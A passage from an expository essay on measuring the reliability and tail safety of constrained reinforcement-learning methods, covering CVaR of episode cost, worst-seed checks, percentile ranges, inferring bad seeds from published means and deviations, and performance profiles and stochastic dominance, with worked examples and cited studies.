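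A second experiment adds two more cases, both on PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 8 there and a tail of 76. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of ORAC, has a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. They give the ratio as 10.2, the largest in the study. The ratio cannot exceed 10, so the excess must come from rounding, and nearly all the cost must have fallen in the worst ten episodes of each hundred. But neither method earned more than a negligible return. Every method in these navigation results that was safe on average but unsafe in the tail was also close to useless, and a reader who checked return as well as mean cost would have rejected all of them. Yang and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian policies, which did learn to reach the goal, are a better example of a danger that averages hide.

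### When the tail will come down

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within budget on navigation tasks without giving up return. They tested four families of constraint, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration:

- **Feasibility gating:** a critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The policy seeks reward where the way looks clear and concentrates on avoiding the violation elsewhere.
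- **Budget as state:** as in *Saute RL*, the agent observes its remaining budget, and it receives a penalty in place of reward once it has overspent.
- **Tail-driven multiplier:** the multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this is a noisy signal. Some configurations used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
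- **Quantile critic:** the policy pays for the predicted tail of each action, and the multiplier follows the measured tail of recent episodes.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, while the tail stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full test on 17 PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without a constraint, and none was tail-safe. They suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so penalising hazards also penalises doing the task.

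A robot that has almost stopped doing its task can still accumulate large costs. It may have stopped inside a hazard, where every further step adds one unit of cost. Yang and colleagues saw something similar early in training, when an agent that had entered a hazard sometimes could not get out.

McCarthy and colleagues had more success on a modified PointGoal1 with a budget of 10. The worst quarter of episodes averaged 31.0 under SAC-Lagrangian, which had a return of 35.1, and 10.0 under ORAC, which had a return of 32.8. On PointButton1, ORAC narrowly missed the budget, with a worst-quarter average of 12.7. Their test was milder because it averaged over the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth, and episodes lasted 400 steps instead of 1,000. They also trained for five million steps, whereas Tetteh and Fleming generally used one million. The failure of the four families therefore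 does not show that the worst episodes on PointGoal1 cannot be controlled, and longer training might have changed the result.

The tail was much easier to control on running tasks with a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for three of four simulated robots and on four of five seeds for the other. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it had a return of 2,868 and a tail of zero. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost instead of the tail was just as safe on the two robots it was tested on. SAC-Lagrangian was also as safe in a one-seed trial when it trained towards a stricter mean-cost target of 10 or 5. This makes sense because the ratio of tail to mean has a ceiling, so a mean close to zero forces the tail down too. A method can therefore have a safe tail without training on it, but its users still need some evidence that the tail is safe.

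Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail comes down when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can stay just under the speed limit and keep most of its reward. All of the HalfCheetah policy's test episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931, compared with only 7% of episodes within budget on PointButton1. The explanation fits all eight tasks in the study, but so would any other difference between running and navigation, because the tail was controllable in all of the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

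To vary the difficulty within one task, they trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using the same single seed each time:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail grows steadily with the number of hazards, except in the second row. The policy trained with two hazards earned no reward, and it had the highest share of episodes within budget but a worse tail than the policy trained with four. Its six bad episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, since the other four in its worst ten had costs of no more than 25 each. Two hazards may be harder than four for some reason, but more likely this run went wrong. One seed per row is too few to tell, and the apparent trend in the other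 four rows is uncertain for the same reason. The test also does not identify a number of hazards at which the tail becomes controllable, since the tail was over budget even with one.

### A hundred clean episodes

A policy with a true violation rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of staying within budget in all of 100 test episodes. By the usual 95% standard, a test with no violations therefore rules out only rates above about 3%. A policy that runs a thousand episodes a day could pass this test and still exceed its budget about 30 times a day.

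CVaR has the same weakness when bad episodes are rare and severe. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest, its true CVaR at level 0.1 is 200. But 100 test episodes have a 13% chance of including no bad ones, and the estimate is then zero.

Choosing the policy with the fewest violations in testing can also make it look safer than it is. If an engineer tests ten policies for 100 episodes each, and every policy has a 3% chance of a violation per episode, there is a 39% chance that at least one policy finishes without a violation. The engineer would naturally pick that one, although it is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would remove this bias.

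The obvious remedy is a longer test. Ruling out failure rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. At 1,000 steps each, that is three million steps, three times as many as Tetteh and Fleming generally used for training. This is practical in a simulator, because running a policy takes less computation than training it, but it may not be on a physical robot. In either case, the result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

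### Learning outside the simulator

A more basic objection is that judging only the final policy assumes training does no damage. If a heating controller learns in an occupied building, or a robot in a working warehouse, its mistakes during training have real consequences, and no later choice of policy can undo them. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for safe policies at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

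Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure for the training period itself, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They argue that one long violation is worse than several brief ones with the same total cost. For each training episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps that incur cost and divide it by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average them over batches, separately for each third of training. A tail version averages only the worst tenth of batches.

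With this measure, they found that the final policy's cost is a poor guide to how dangerous training was. On one level of a simple two-dimensional task, SAC-Lagrangian finished with a mean cost of 3.3 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 9.4. Yet in the middle third of training, the longest violations in SAC-Lagrangian's worst batches took up 63% of an episode, compared with 22% for TRPO-Lagrangian. On PointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, SAC-Lagrangian's final policies had a much higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian's (182 compared with 75), but its violations in the last third of training were much shorter (21% of an episode compared with 58%). All figures are averages over three seeds.

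EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian scored well on the two-dimensional task partly because it had stopped exploring and took the shortest path through the forbidden zone, which kept each violation brief. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the average cost curve.

A system that keeps learning after installation has no final policy to test, because each update replaces the policy that passed. Even an engineer who trains only in simulation will need a new policy when the robot or the building changes. Training again with the same method may produce a bad policy, and the old policy's 100 episodes don't measure how often that happens.

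## The case for measuring the worst training runs

A paper on a new training method describes a procedure that readers will rerun with their own seeds on their own robots. Supporters of measuring the worst runs therefore conclude that the chance of getting a bad policy is a property of the method, much as a defect rate is a property of a production line.

The chance of a bad run matters even to users who test every policy before installing it, because they spend computing time on runs that fail. In the invented example, six of method B's ten runs combine a decent return with a cost inside the budget, so a user who keeps training until a policy passes will need 1/0.6, or about 1.7, runs on average. Nine of method A's ten runs pass, so its users need about 1.1. If a system retrains itself with method B and installs the result untested, one update in five would put an unsafe policy into use.

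### Variation over time, across runs and across episodes

Chan and colleagues separate three sources of variation and measure the dispersion and risk of each. Dispersion is how widely the ordinary results vary, and risk is how bad the worst results are.

| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations | CVaR of those changes; CVaR of the drawdown |
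| Across runs | Interquartile range between runs, after smoothing each learning curve | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Across episodes of one trained policy | Interquartile range of episode scores | CVaR of episode scores |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues measure variation over time using changes in the score instead of the score itself, so that steady improvement does not count as instability. The drawdown at any moment is the gap between the current score and the best score so far. If a run scores 5, 9, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 13, it never loses more than 1 point between evaluations, but its drawdown reaches 3. A slow decline like this would show up in the CVaR of the drawdown but not in the CVaR of the changes.

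Risk across runs is the CVaR of the final scores of $n$ runs. With $\alpha n$ equal to a whole number $k$, and the runs sorted from lowest to highest, the two versions are

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{return}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar{R}_{(i)}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{cost}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n}\bar{C}_{(i)}.$$

Chan and colleagues wrote only about performance, so the version for cost is an adaptation. With ten runs and $\alpha = 0.2$, each figure is the average of two runs:

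| | A: return | B: return | A: mean cost | B: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Interquartile range | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 18.5 | 7 | 25.5 | 70 |

The averages are equal, but the tails differ greatly. B's tail figures for return and cost come from different runs, since its two policies with the lowest returns also had the lowest costs. No single B policy has both a return near 7 and a cost near 70.

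The middle row shows how a measure of dispersion can mislead. B looks more consistent by the interquartile range of cost, because eight of its ten runs have costs between 10 and 12 and the range ignores the other two. Chan and colleagues pair the interquartile range with CVaR because the range cuts off the tails. A paper that adopts only their dispersion measure could present B as highly reliable.

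### Normalising and comparing

Scores on different tasks have different scales, and variation tends to grow with performance. Chan and colleagues therefore divide their training measures by each method's performance range, from its starting level to its 95th percentile. If B starts at a return of zero and its 95th percentile is 25, its tail return of 7 becomes 0.28. For episodes of a fixed policy, where the starting level may be unknown, they divide by the median instead.

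Treating cost this way would flatter a method whose costs vary widely, because its divisor would be large. The budget is a natural unit for cost, and in that unit the tails are 1.02 for A and 2.8 for B. Chan and colleagues also rank the methods within each task and average the ranks over tasks. That is sensible when rewards have no common scale, but an average rank cannot show whether any method stayed within its budget.

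A permutation test checks whether two methods really differ. It pools the runs of both methods, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the difference and repeats this thousands of times. If the random groups often differ as much as the real ones did, the evidence that the methods differ is weak.

The same test can be applied directly to the cost tails of A and B, where the observed gap is 70 minus 25.5, or 44.5. Randomly dealing the runs into two groups puts both of B's unsafe runs in the same group 47% of the time (9/19), and every such deal produces a gap at least that large. So by this test the difference in tails could easily be luck, even though B had two policies far over budget and A had none. The tail figure depends on only two runs out of ten.

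### One bad defender in twenty-five

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, apply part of the scheme to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They compared several reward functions, trained 25 runs for each configuration and evaluated every final policy for 1,000 episodes. They report dispersion over time, dispersion across runs and the CVaR of episodes at level 0.05, but not CVaR across runs.

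One of their results shows why that omission matters. The defender protects a network of 50 machines, moves first and can place decoys. One reward function gives +1 when no machine is compromised and −1 when all of them are. Of the 25 runs trained with it, 24 learned the optimal policy, under which the attacker compromises nothing. The average over all 25 was 0.81 compromised machines. If the other 24 contributed zero, the remaining run's policy left about 20 of the 50 machines compromised (25 × 0.81).

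The interquartile range of those 25 scores is zero. CVaR at level 0.2, the average of the worst five runs, is about 4 machines. At level 0.04, it is the score of the one bad run, about 20 machines. Going by these runs, an administrator who trained this defender once and trusted it would have had a 4% chance of a disaster, which the interquartile range does not show.

Bates and colleagues also changed the dispersion measure, in a way that may make it misleading. They take each run's average reward $R_i$ over the last fifth of training, rescale it and then compute the interquartile range:

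$$R'_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad DR' = \text{IQR}(R'_1, \dots, R'_n).$$

They do not specify which runs supply $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If these are the mean and standard deviation of the same $n$ runs, dividing by $\sigma$ removes the spread that the measure should capture, because a few terrible runs inflate $\sigma$ and lower the score. On the invented returns, the raw interquartile range is 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, but the rescaled version is 1.4 for A and 0.5 for B, which makes the less reliable method look more reliable. A standard deviation taken over all the reward functions together would avoid this problem.

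They advise other researchers to report the risk of a trained policy's episodes together with both kinds of dispersion. They could add CVaR across runs without further experiments, because they already have the 25 scores.

### A range that reaches the failed runs

Researchers usually report variation across runs as a standard deviation, which describes a distribution well if it is close to normal. Tanaka and Mahmood checked whether the distributions were normal, using 100 runs of PPO and 100 of SAC on each of their 59 tasks. They applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how far a sample departs from a normal distribution. About 68% of the distributions departed significantly from normal. Some of these were lopsided and some had two separate peaks.

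With two peaks, the standard deviation fails in a predictable way. Suppose a share $p$ of runs fail and score 0 while the rest succeed and score 1. The mean is $1-p$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the lower edge of a band of one standard deviation around the mean is

$$1 - p - \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is above zero whenever $p$ is less than a half. Any failed group that is a minority therefore lies outside the band. This accounts for the failed pendulum runs that the band missed: with $p = 0.3$, its lower edge is at 0.24.

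Tanaka and Mahmood propose the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, divided by the range of scores possible on the task:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m},$$

where $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$th percentile over runs, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. On most of their tasks these are 1,000 and 0. (Where nobody can work out the limits, they use the highest and lowest scores seen in any experiment.) For comparison they trained ordinary supervised networks many times, and the largest value they found there was 5%, which they adopt as a rough standard for acceptable variation. PPO averaged 29% over the 21 tasks used for this comparison.

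Tanaka and Mahmood arrived at those 21 tasks by starting with 48 and excluding every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200. They did this because runs that all fail have very similar scores, so a narrow range can mean consistent success or consistent failure. The range should be reported with a measure of how high the scores are, and they also report the median and the 5th percentile.

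In their main analysis, a run's score is its average return over all of training rather than the quality of the finished policy, so a slow learner counts as a poor run even if it ends well. When they used only the last 100,000 steps, PPO's average range rose to 33%, so its runs did not converge on these tasks as training went on.

Applying the measure to costs instead of returns requires a careful choice of divisor. With the usual interpolation between data points, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of cost is 5.1 for method A and 62 for method B. If an episode can cost at most 1,000, dividing by that maximum gives 0.5% and 6.2%, so B only just exceeds the 5% standard even though one in five of its policies is unsafe. Dividing by the cost budget instead gives 0.2 and 2.5, which reflects the danger much better.

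The percentile range can also miss rare failures. It leaves out the most extreme 5% of runs at each end so that a single freak result cannot distort it. Of the 25 network defenders, 24 scored perfectly and one failed disastrously, which gives a percentile range of zero. Yet a 4% failure rate matters a great deal to anyone guarding a network.

### Runs in hand and runs to come

Tanaka and Mahmood compare their percentile range with the tolerance interval, which other researchers had recommended. A percentile range describes the runs already trained, while a tolerance interval contains, with a stated confidence, a stated share of all the runs the method would produce, including those not yet trained. The tolerance interval is much wider when there are few runs, but the two nearly coincide when there are many.

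The difference is large at the sample sizes common in this field. Take the widest interval that $n$ runs can supply without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, from the lowest result to the highest. The probability that it contains at least a share $\beta$ of future runs is

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n}.$$

With ten runs, the interval from the lowest to the highest result covers at least 90% of future runs ($\beta = 0.9$) with only 26% confidence. A researcher who wants 95% confidence cannot construct such an interval from ten runs without assuming a particular distribution.

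Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the simpler range because readers can interpret it easily, and they judge the extra rigour unnecessary for describing variation. That seems right for describing an experiment, but the argument for measuring bad seeds began with people who will rerun the method and need to know about future runs. Even if a tolerance interval is too wide to be useful otherwise, they can at least see from it how little ten runs have established.

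### Safe on every seed

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning can ask whether each policy stays within its budget, which is a sharper question than how much runs vary. In their comparison on running and navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming classify a method as safe on a task only if it is tail-safe on every seed. This rule covers both tails, the worst episodes within a run and the worst run across seeds.

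PPO-Lagrangian shows what the rule adds. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its mean cost is 7.5 and its CVaR, averaged over three seeds, is 18. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the figures are 4.1 and 15. All four numbers are within the budget, but on each robot at least one of the three policies has a CVaR above 25, so the method fails the rule on both. A reader might have rejected it on Ant anyway, because its return was 171, compared with 2,909 for SAC-Lagrangian. On Hopper its return of 517 was modest but not negligible, and only the check on individual seeds reveals the problem.

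Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, report a related figure, the share of safe episodes for the worst seed. They trained each method from ten seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per policy. In one task a simulated quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop that rises above a ceiling of 3 metres, and an episode is safe if the aircraft never crosses the ceiling. These are three of the methods:

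| Method | Safe episodes, all seeds | IQM over seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% |
| SAC with a large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

CPO's first two figures would result if seven policies were always safe and three never were. The average across all ten would be 70%. Trimming would leave five policies that are always safe and one that never is, for an average of 83.3%. Other combinations could give the same numbers, but with a zero in the last column, the CPO policies can't all be safe about 70% of the time. The zero appears even though Yun and colleagues had already chosen one saved policy per seed after periodic tests.

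In the other task, a vehicle has to stay in its lane. Model predictive shielding, which overrides an action if the vehicle could not recover safely afterwards, was safe in 97.8% of episodes overall and in 96.8% for its worst seed. Because these figures are so close, the failures are spread almost evenly over the policies, and training again would not help.

Yun and colleagues' own method was safe in every episode on all ten seeds, in both tasks. Its policy network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action from which a backup policy can still bring the system to a known safe region. This requires a model of how the system moves. The layer does not depend on what the network learned from a given seed, which explains why no seed had unsafe episodes. When the researchers switched the layer off in one trained quadrotor policy, all 1,000 test episodes exceeded the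 ceiling. A method can thus be designed to prevent the safety violations that otherwise occur on the worst seeds, and reporting the worst seed shows when it succeeds.

Rules based on the worst seed have two weaknesses. They don't account for the size of a violation. If every run's mean cost must be at most 25, method A fails because of a run at 26, and method B fails because of a run at 90. The rules also become stricter as researchers train more seeds. OQ-SAC's one failure on the running tasks came on Walker2d, the only task where it had five seeds instead of three. If Tetteh and Fleming had trained only three of those five, they would have had a 40% chance of missing the bad one and declaring the method safe. CVaR across runs at a fixed level is less sensitive to the number of seeds, since it estimates the same quantity however many runs there are. With three seeds, however, CVaR at level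 0.2 is just the worst run's cost.

### Finding a bad seed in a published table

Many papers report only a mean and a standard deviation for each method. When there are few runs, readers can infer a lot about the worst run from those two figures.

If three runs have mean $m$ and population standard deviation $s$ (dividing the sum of squares by three), and the worst run exceeds the mean by $e$, then the other two fall below the mean by a total of $e$. The three squared deviations add up to $3s^2$.

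- The sum of squares is smallest, for a given $e$, when the other two runs share the shortfall equally. It is then $e^2 + 2(e/2)^2 = 1.5e^2$. So $3s^2 \ge 1.5e^2$, and $e$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$.
- The sum is largest when one of the other runs is just as bad as the worst. The deviations are then $e$, $e$ and $-2e$, with squares adding up to $6e^2$. So $3s^2 \le 6e^2$, and $e$ is at least $s/\sqrt{2}$.

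For $n$ runs the same reasoning gives

$$m + \frac{s}{\sqrt{n-1}} \;\le\; \text{worst run} \;\le\; m + s\sqrt{n-1}.$$

If the left side is above the budget, at least one run exceeded it. If the right side is within the budget, every run stayed within it. Otherwise, the reported figures are not enough to determine whether any run exceeded the budget.

Costs are never negative, and this adds a further limit. Three non-negative values with mean $m$ have a sum of $3m$, so their squares add up to at most $9m^2$. Their variance is then at most $3m^2 - m^2 = 2m^2$, and so

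$$s \le \sqrt{2}\,m.$$

The standard deviation reaches this limit only when two of the values are zero and the third is $3m$, so a standard deviation about 1.41 times the mean indicates two clean runs and one bad one.

Tetteh and Fleming say they use the population version across seeds, so these formulas apply to their tables. The figures below are CVaRs of episodic cost, with a budget of 25.

| Method and task | Runs | Mean ± deviation | Worst run |
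|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Hopper | 3 | 18 ± 18 | 31 to 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Ant | 3 | 15 ± 8 | 21 to 26 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Hopper | 3 | 97 ± 137 | about 291 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Walker2d | 3 | 6.8 ± 9.6 | about 20 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Ant | 3 | 6.1 ± 2.0 | 7.5 to 8.9 |
| OQ-SAC, Walker2d | 5 | 10.7 ± 10.1 | 16 to 31 |

For PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, the printed figures alone prove that one seed was over budget. On Ant they don't, and the proof is Tetteh and Fleming's statement that a seed failed. Combined with that statement, the figures show that the failure was slight, because the worst seed's CVaR was at most about 27.5, even with a generous allowance for rounding. The last row provides a check on the method, since the paper reports the worst seed as 28.3, which is inside the range.

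SAC-Lagrangian's result on Hopper is at the limit, because its standard deviation of 137 is $\sqrt{2}$ times its mean of 97. One seed must have had a CVaR of about 291, nearly twelve times the budget, while the other two had CVaRs totalling at most about two. The Walker2d result is also at the limit, but its outlying run was still within budget. The ratio therefore shows that one run was an outlier, but the size of the mean is needed to tell whether that run was unsafe.

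The Hopper result also shows that averages can be too harsh. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost there was 70, high enough for a reader to reject the method, but almost all of that cost came from one run with a mean of about 210, since a run's mean cost cannot exceed its CVaR. The three returns were $1{,}164 \pm 222$, and by the same formula, applied to the minimum instead of the maximum, none was below about 850. The method thus produced one dangerous policy and two that did the task with almost no cost. A user who could test policies before use would have discarded one training run in three. Without testing, the chance of installing the dangerous policy would have been one in three, as far as three seeds can indicate.

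### A safe average with an unsafe seed

The calculation applies to another paper only if that paper's standard deviation is taken across seeds, not episodes. The reader also has to know which version of the deviation the paper reports. Many programs compute the sample version, which divides by $n-1$. For three runs, that version can be at most $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, times the mean, and the worst run lies between $m + s/\sqrt{3}$ and $m + 2s/\sqrt{3}$.

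In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) present O3SRL, a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded data instead of by trial and error. They set a tight cost budget of 5 and report costs as multiples of it, so the limit is 1. They describe O3SRL as the only method in their comparison that stays within the limit on all eight tasks. On one of these, DroneRun, its cost is $0.68 \pm 1.18$.

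The paper states that its deviations are over three seeds, each tested for 20 episodes, and its table supports this. The ratio of deviation to mean on DroneRun is 1.74, which matches $\sqrt{3}$ allowing for rounding, and no cost in the table exceeds that ratio by more than rounding could explain. With the sample standard deviation, $\sqrt{3}$ is the largest ratio possible for three non-negative costs, but deviations over 60 pooled episodes could exceed it. The DroneRun ratio is also too high for the population standard deviation, so the paper must have used the sample version.

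Two of the three DroneRun policies therefore had a cost of almost zero, and the third had a cost of about 2.04, twice the budget. O3SRL satisfies the constraint on average but breaks it on one of the three seeds. It does well on the other seven tasks, where the formulas imply that no seed can have exceeded 0.63 of the budget. A competing method, CDT, meets the constraint on average on CarRun, with a cost of $0.90 \pm 0.34$, but at least one of its seeds must have reached about 1.1, which is over the budget.

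Another competing method, CCAC, has a cost of $10.19 \pm 17.65$ on the BallCircle task. The standard deviation is again $\sqrt{3}$ times the mean, so two seeds had almost no cost and the third had a cost of about 31 times the budget. Chemingui and colleagues mark CCAC as unsafe on BallCircle and O3SRL as safe on DroneRun, although in each case two seeds stayed within the budget and one exceeded it.

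## The case for comparing whole distributions of return and cost

Every summary so far requires someone to choose how much to trim, what share of runs makes up the tail, which percentiles to subtract, or whether one bad seed is enough to reject a method. On the invented data, methods A and B tie on average return, B leads on the interquartile mean (IQM), and A leads on CVaR at level 0.2. All three results are correct, so an author who reports only one in effect chooses how the methods rank. Supporters of a fourth view would leave that choice to the reader. They want papers to show the results of all runs as a curve and to compare methods by their curves.

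### Performance profiles

The usual curve is the performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues adapted from the testing of optimisation software. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score above $\tau$. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs on each and all scores $x_{m,n}$ on a common scale, it is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

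where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Since low costs are good, the natural curve for cost is the share of runs at or below a threshold $c$. For one task with $n$ runs,

$$\hat{G}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\bar{C}_i \le c].$$

At $c = d$ this is the share of runs that respect the budget. On both curves, higher is better. Some points on the curves for A and B are:

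| Return above | 5 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 20% |

| Cost at or below | 12 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

At the budget of 25, nine A runs and eight B runs comply. The curves also show how much these counts depend on the budget. A's cost curve climbs from 10% to 100% between 20 and 26, so a slightly lower budget would rule out most of its runs. B's curve is flat from 12 to just under 50, so the same eight runs would comply at any budget in that range.

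Several common summary statistics are points on these curves or areas defined by them. The median return is where the return curve crosses 50%, and the mean return is the area under that curve, provided that no return is negative. The average excess cost is the area between the cost curve and 100%, to the right of the budget. For B, the gap between the cost curve and 100% is 20% for costs between 25 and 50, and 10% for costs between 50 and 90, so the area is $0.2 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 40 = 9$, as before.

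A single run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any threshold, however extreme its score. Trimming is usually meant to protect against outliers, and the profile does this without deleting any runs. The axis needs to be long enough to include the worst runs. If a plot of B's costs stopped at 60, readers would see that one run in ten had a cost above 60, but not whether that cost was 61 or 900.

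Agarwal and colleagues use the stratified bootstrap to put a 95% confidence band around the curve. At a cost of 25, the band goes from 70% to 100% for A and from 50% to 100% for B, so ten runs are too few to tell which method complies more often. The 95% confidence applies to each threshold separately, so the true curve has a greater than 5% chance of leaving the band somewhere. A band based on the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality must extend 43 percentage points either side of a ten-run curve to contain the whole true curve with 95% confidence. The bootstrap band also has zero width wherever all the runs comply, because every resample then complies too. This happens to A's band at a cost of 26, even though ten compliant runs do not prove that an eleventh would comply.

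### When one curve beats another

One method has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its curve is at least as high at every threshold and higher at some. Anyone who prefers more return to less should then choose the dominant method, whatever their attitude to risk. Neither A nor B dominates the other. More A runs than B runs exceed any threshold from 4 up to 19, and more B runs than A runs exceed any threshold from 19 up to 25. Agarwal and colleagues note that profiles usually cross on benchmarks with many tasks. On 55 Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN had a higher curve than the algorithm Rainbow at thresholds above twice the human score, and a lower one at thresholds below that.

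Second-order dominance, which economists use to compare investments, can settle some of these cases by assuming an aversion to risk. Choose a target return $t$ and measure how far each run falls short of it, counting zero for runs that reach it. A dominates B to second order if A's average shortfall is never larger, and is smaller for some target:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, t - R_A)] \le \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, t - R_B)] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

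When both methods have the same number of runs, an easier check is to add up the $k$ worst results of each method for every $k$.

| Runs added, worst first | A: return | B: return | A: cost | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 26 | 90 |
| 2 | 37 | 14 | 51 | 140 |
| 5 | 96 | 79 | 122 | 176 |
| 8 | 157 | 150 | 189 | 210 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 230 | 230 |

A is ahead on both measures in every row except the last, where A and B tie, and it is also ahead at the values of $k$ omitted from the table. A therefore dominates B to second order on return and on cost. Dividing each total by $k$ gives the CVaR at level $k/10$, so second-order dominance is equivalent to having a CVaR at least as good at every level, and the comparison doesn't require choosing $\alpha$.

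By a standard theorem, if A dominates B to second order on return, then A is at least as good as B for any risk-averse judge, meaning one who values each extra unit of return no more than the last. The same holds for cost, where a risk-averse judge considers each extra unit at least as bad as the last.

A small change in returns would overturn this verdict. If each B run had earned just 0.1 more, B would have had the higher average, and a judge who hardly minded risk would have chosen it. The dominance on return would be gone, even though B's worst runs would be only 0.1 better.

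The theorem also does not cover a judge who asks only whether a run stays within budget, because such a judge treats costs of 26 and 90 alike and so is not risk-averse. With a budget of 25, this judge still prefers A, since nine A runs comply and eight B runs do. With a budget of 20, the judge prefers B, since eight B runs comply and only one A run does, even though the average excess is 3 for A and 10 for B. Dominance can thus free readers from choosing a tail level, but they still have to decide whether the size of a violation matters.

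### One run against another

Another way to compare two distributions is to draw one run from each and ask which is better. Agarwal and colleagues call the chance that method $X$ beats method $Y$ the probability of improvement, and average it over tasks:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m).$$

Pairing each of A's ten runs with each of B's ten gives 100 pairs. B has the higher return in 72 of them, A in 23, and the other five are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, B beats A on return with probability 0.745. B also has the lower cost in 80 of the 100 pairs. B usually wins on each measure, but every risk-averse judge prefers A on both.

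The two results are compatible because the probability of improvement ignores the size of a win. B leads by an average of 3.7 when its return is higher and trails by an average of 11.5 when its return is lower. Ignoring size is a serious defect in a safety comparison, because a method can win most pairs by a little and lose the rest catastrophically.

The measure is more useful as a check on claims of progress. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues took pairs of algorithms in which the newer one had been claimed as an improvement, and computed the chance that it did better. For several pairs, the chance was only 50% to 70%. The measure may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three methods have runs scoring 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

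### Too many curves

Tanaka and Mahmood object that profiles become unmanageable when there are many tasks. A curve that pools the tasks cannot show how much runs vary on any one of them, so each task needs its own curves. Their own experiments, with two algorithms on 59 tasks, would need 118 curves (they print the number as 108), which they consider too laborious for readers. They prefer one percentile range per task. Safe reinforcement learning would double the number of curves, because each method needs one for cost as well as one for return.

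The objection is a good argument against printing every curve. Pooling does not really answer it, because a pooled curve, like a pooled IQM, can hide the tasks where no run complies.

But a curve over ten runs contains only ten numbers, and authors can put those in an appendix or a data file. Readers can then draw the curves they need or compute whichever summary they prefer. This takes almost no extra work, since authors have to compute the run averages anyway. Reporting a few summaries in the main text and providing a complete table of runs would give both sides most of what they want.

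### Return and cost in the same run

The table of runs has a further advantage, because two separate curves leave out which return belongs to which cost. Suppose a user needs a policy with a return of at least 15 and a cost of at most 25. B's return curve shows that eight runs meet the first requirement, and its cost curve shows that eight meet the second. If the same two runs failed both, eight would be usable. In fact B's low-return runs and its high-cost runs are different runs, so only six are. The curves alone are consistent with six, seven or eight. In general, if a share $a$ of runs meets one requirement and a share $b$ meets the other, the share that meets both lies between

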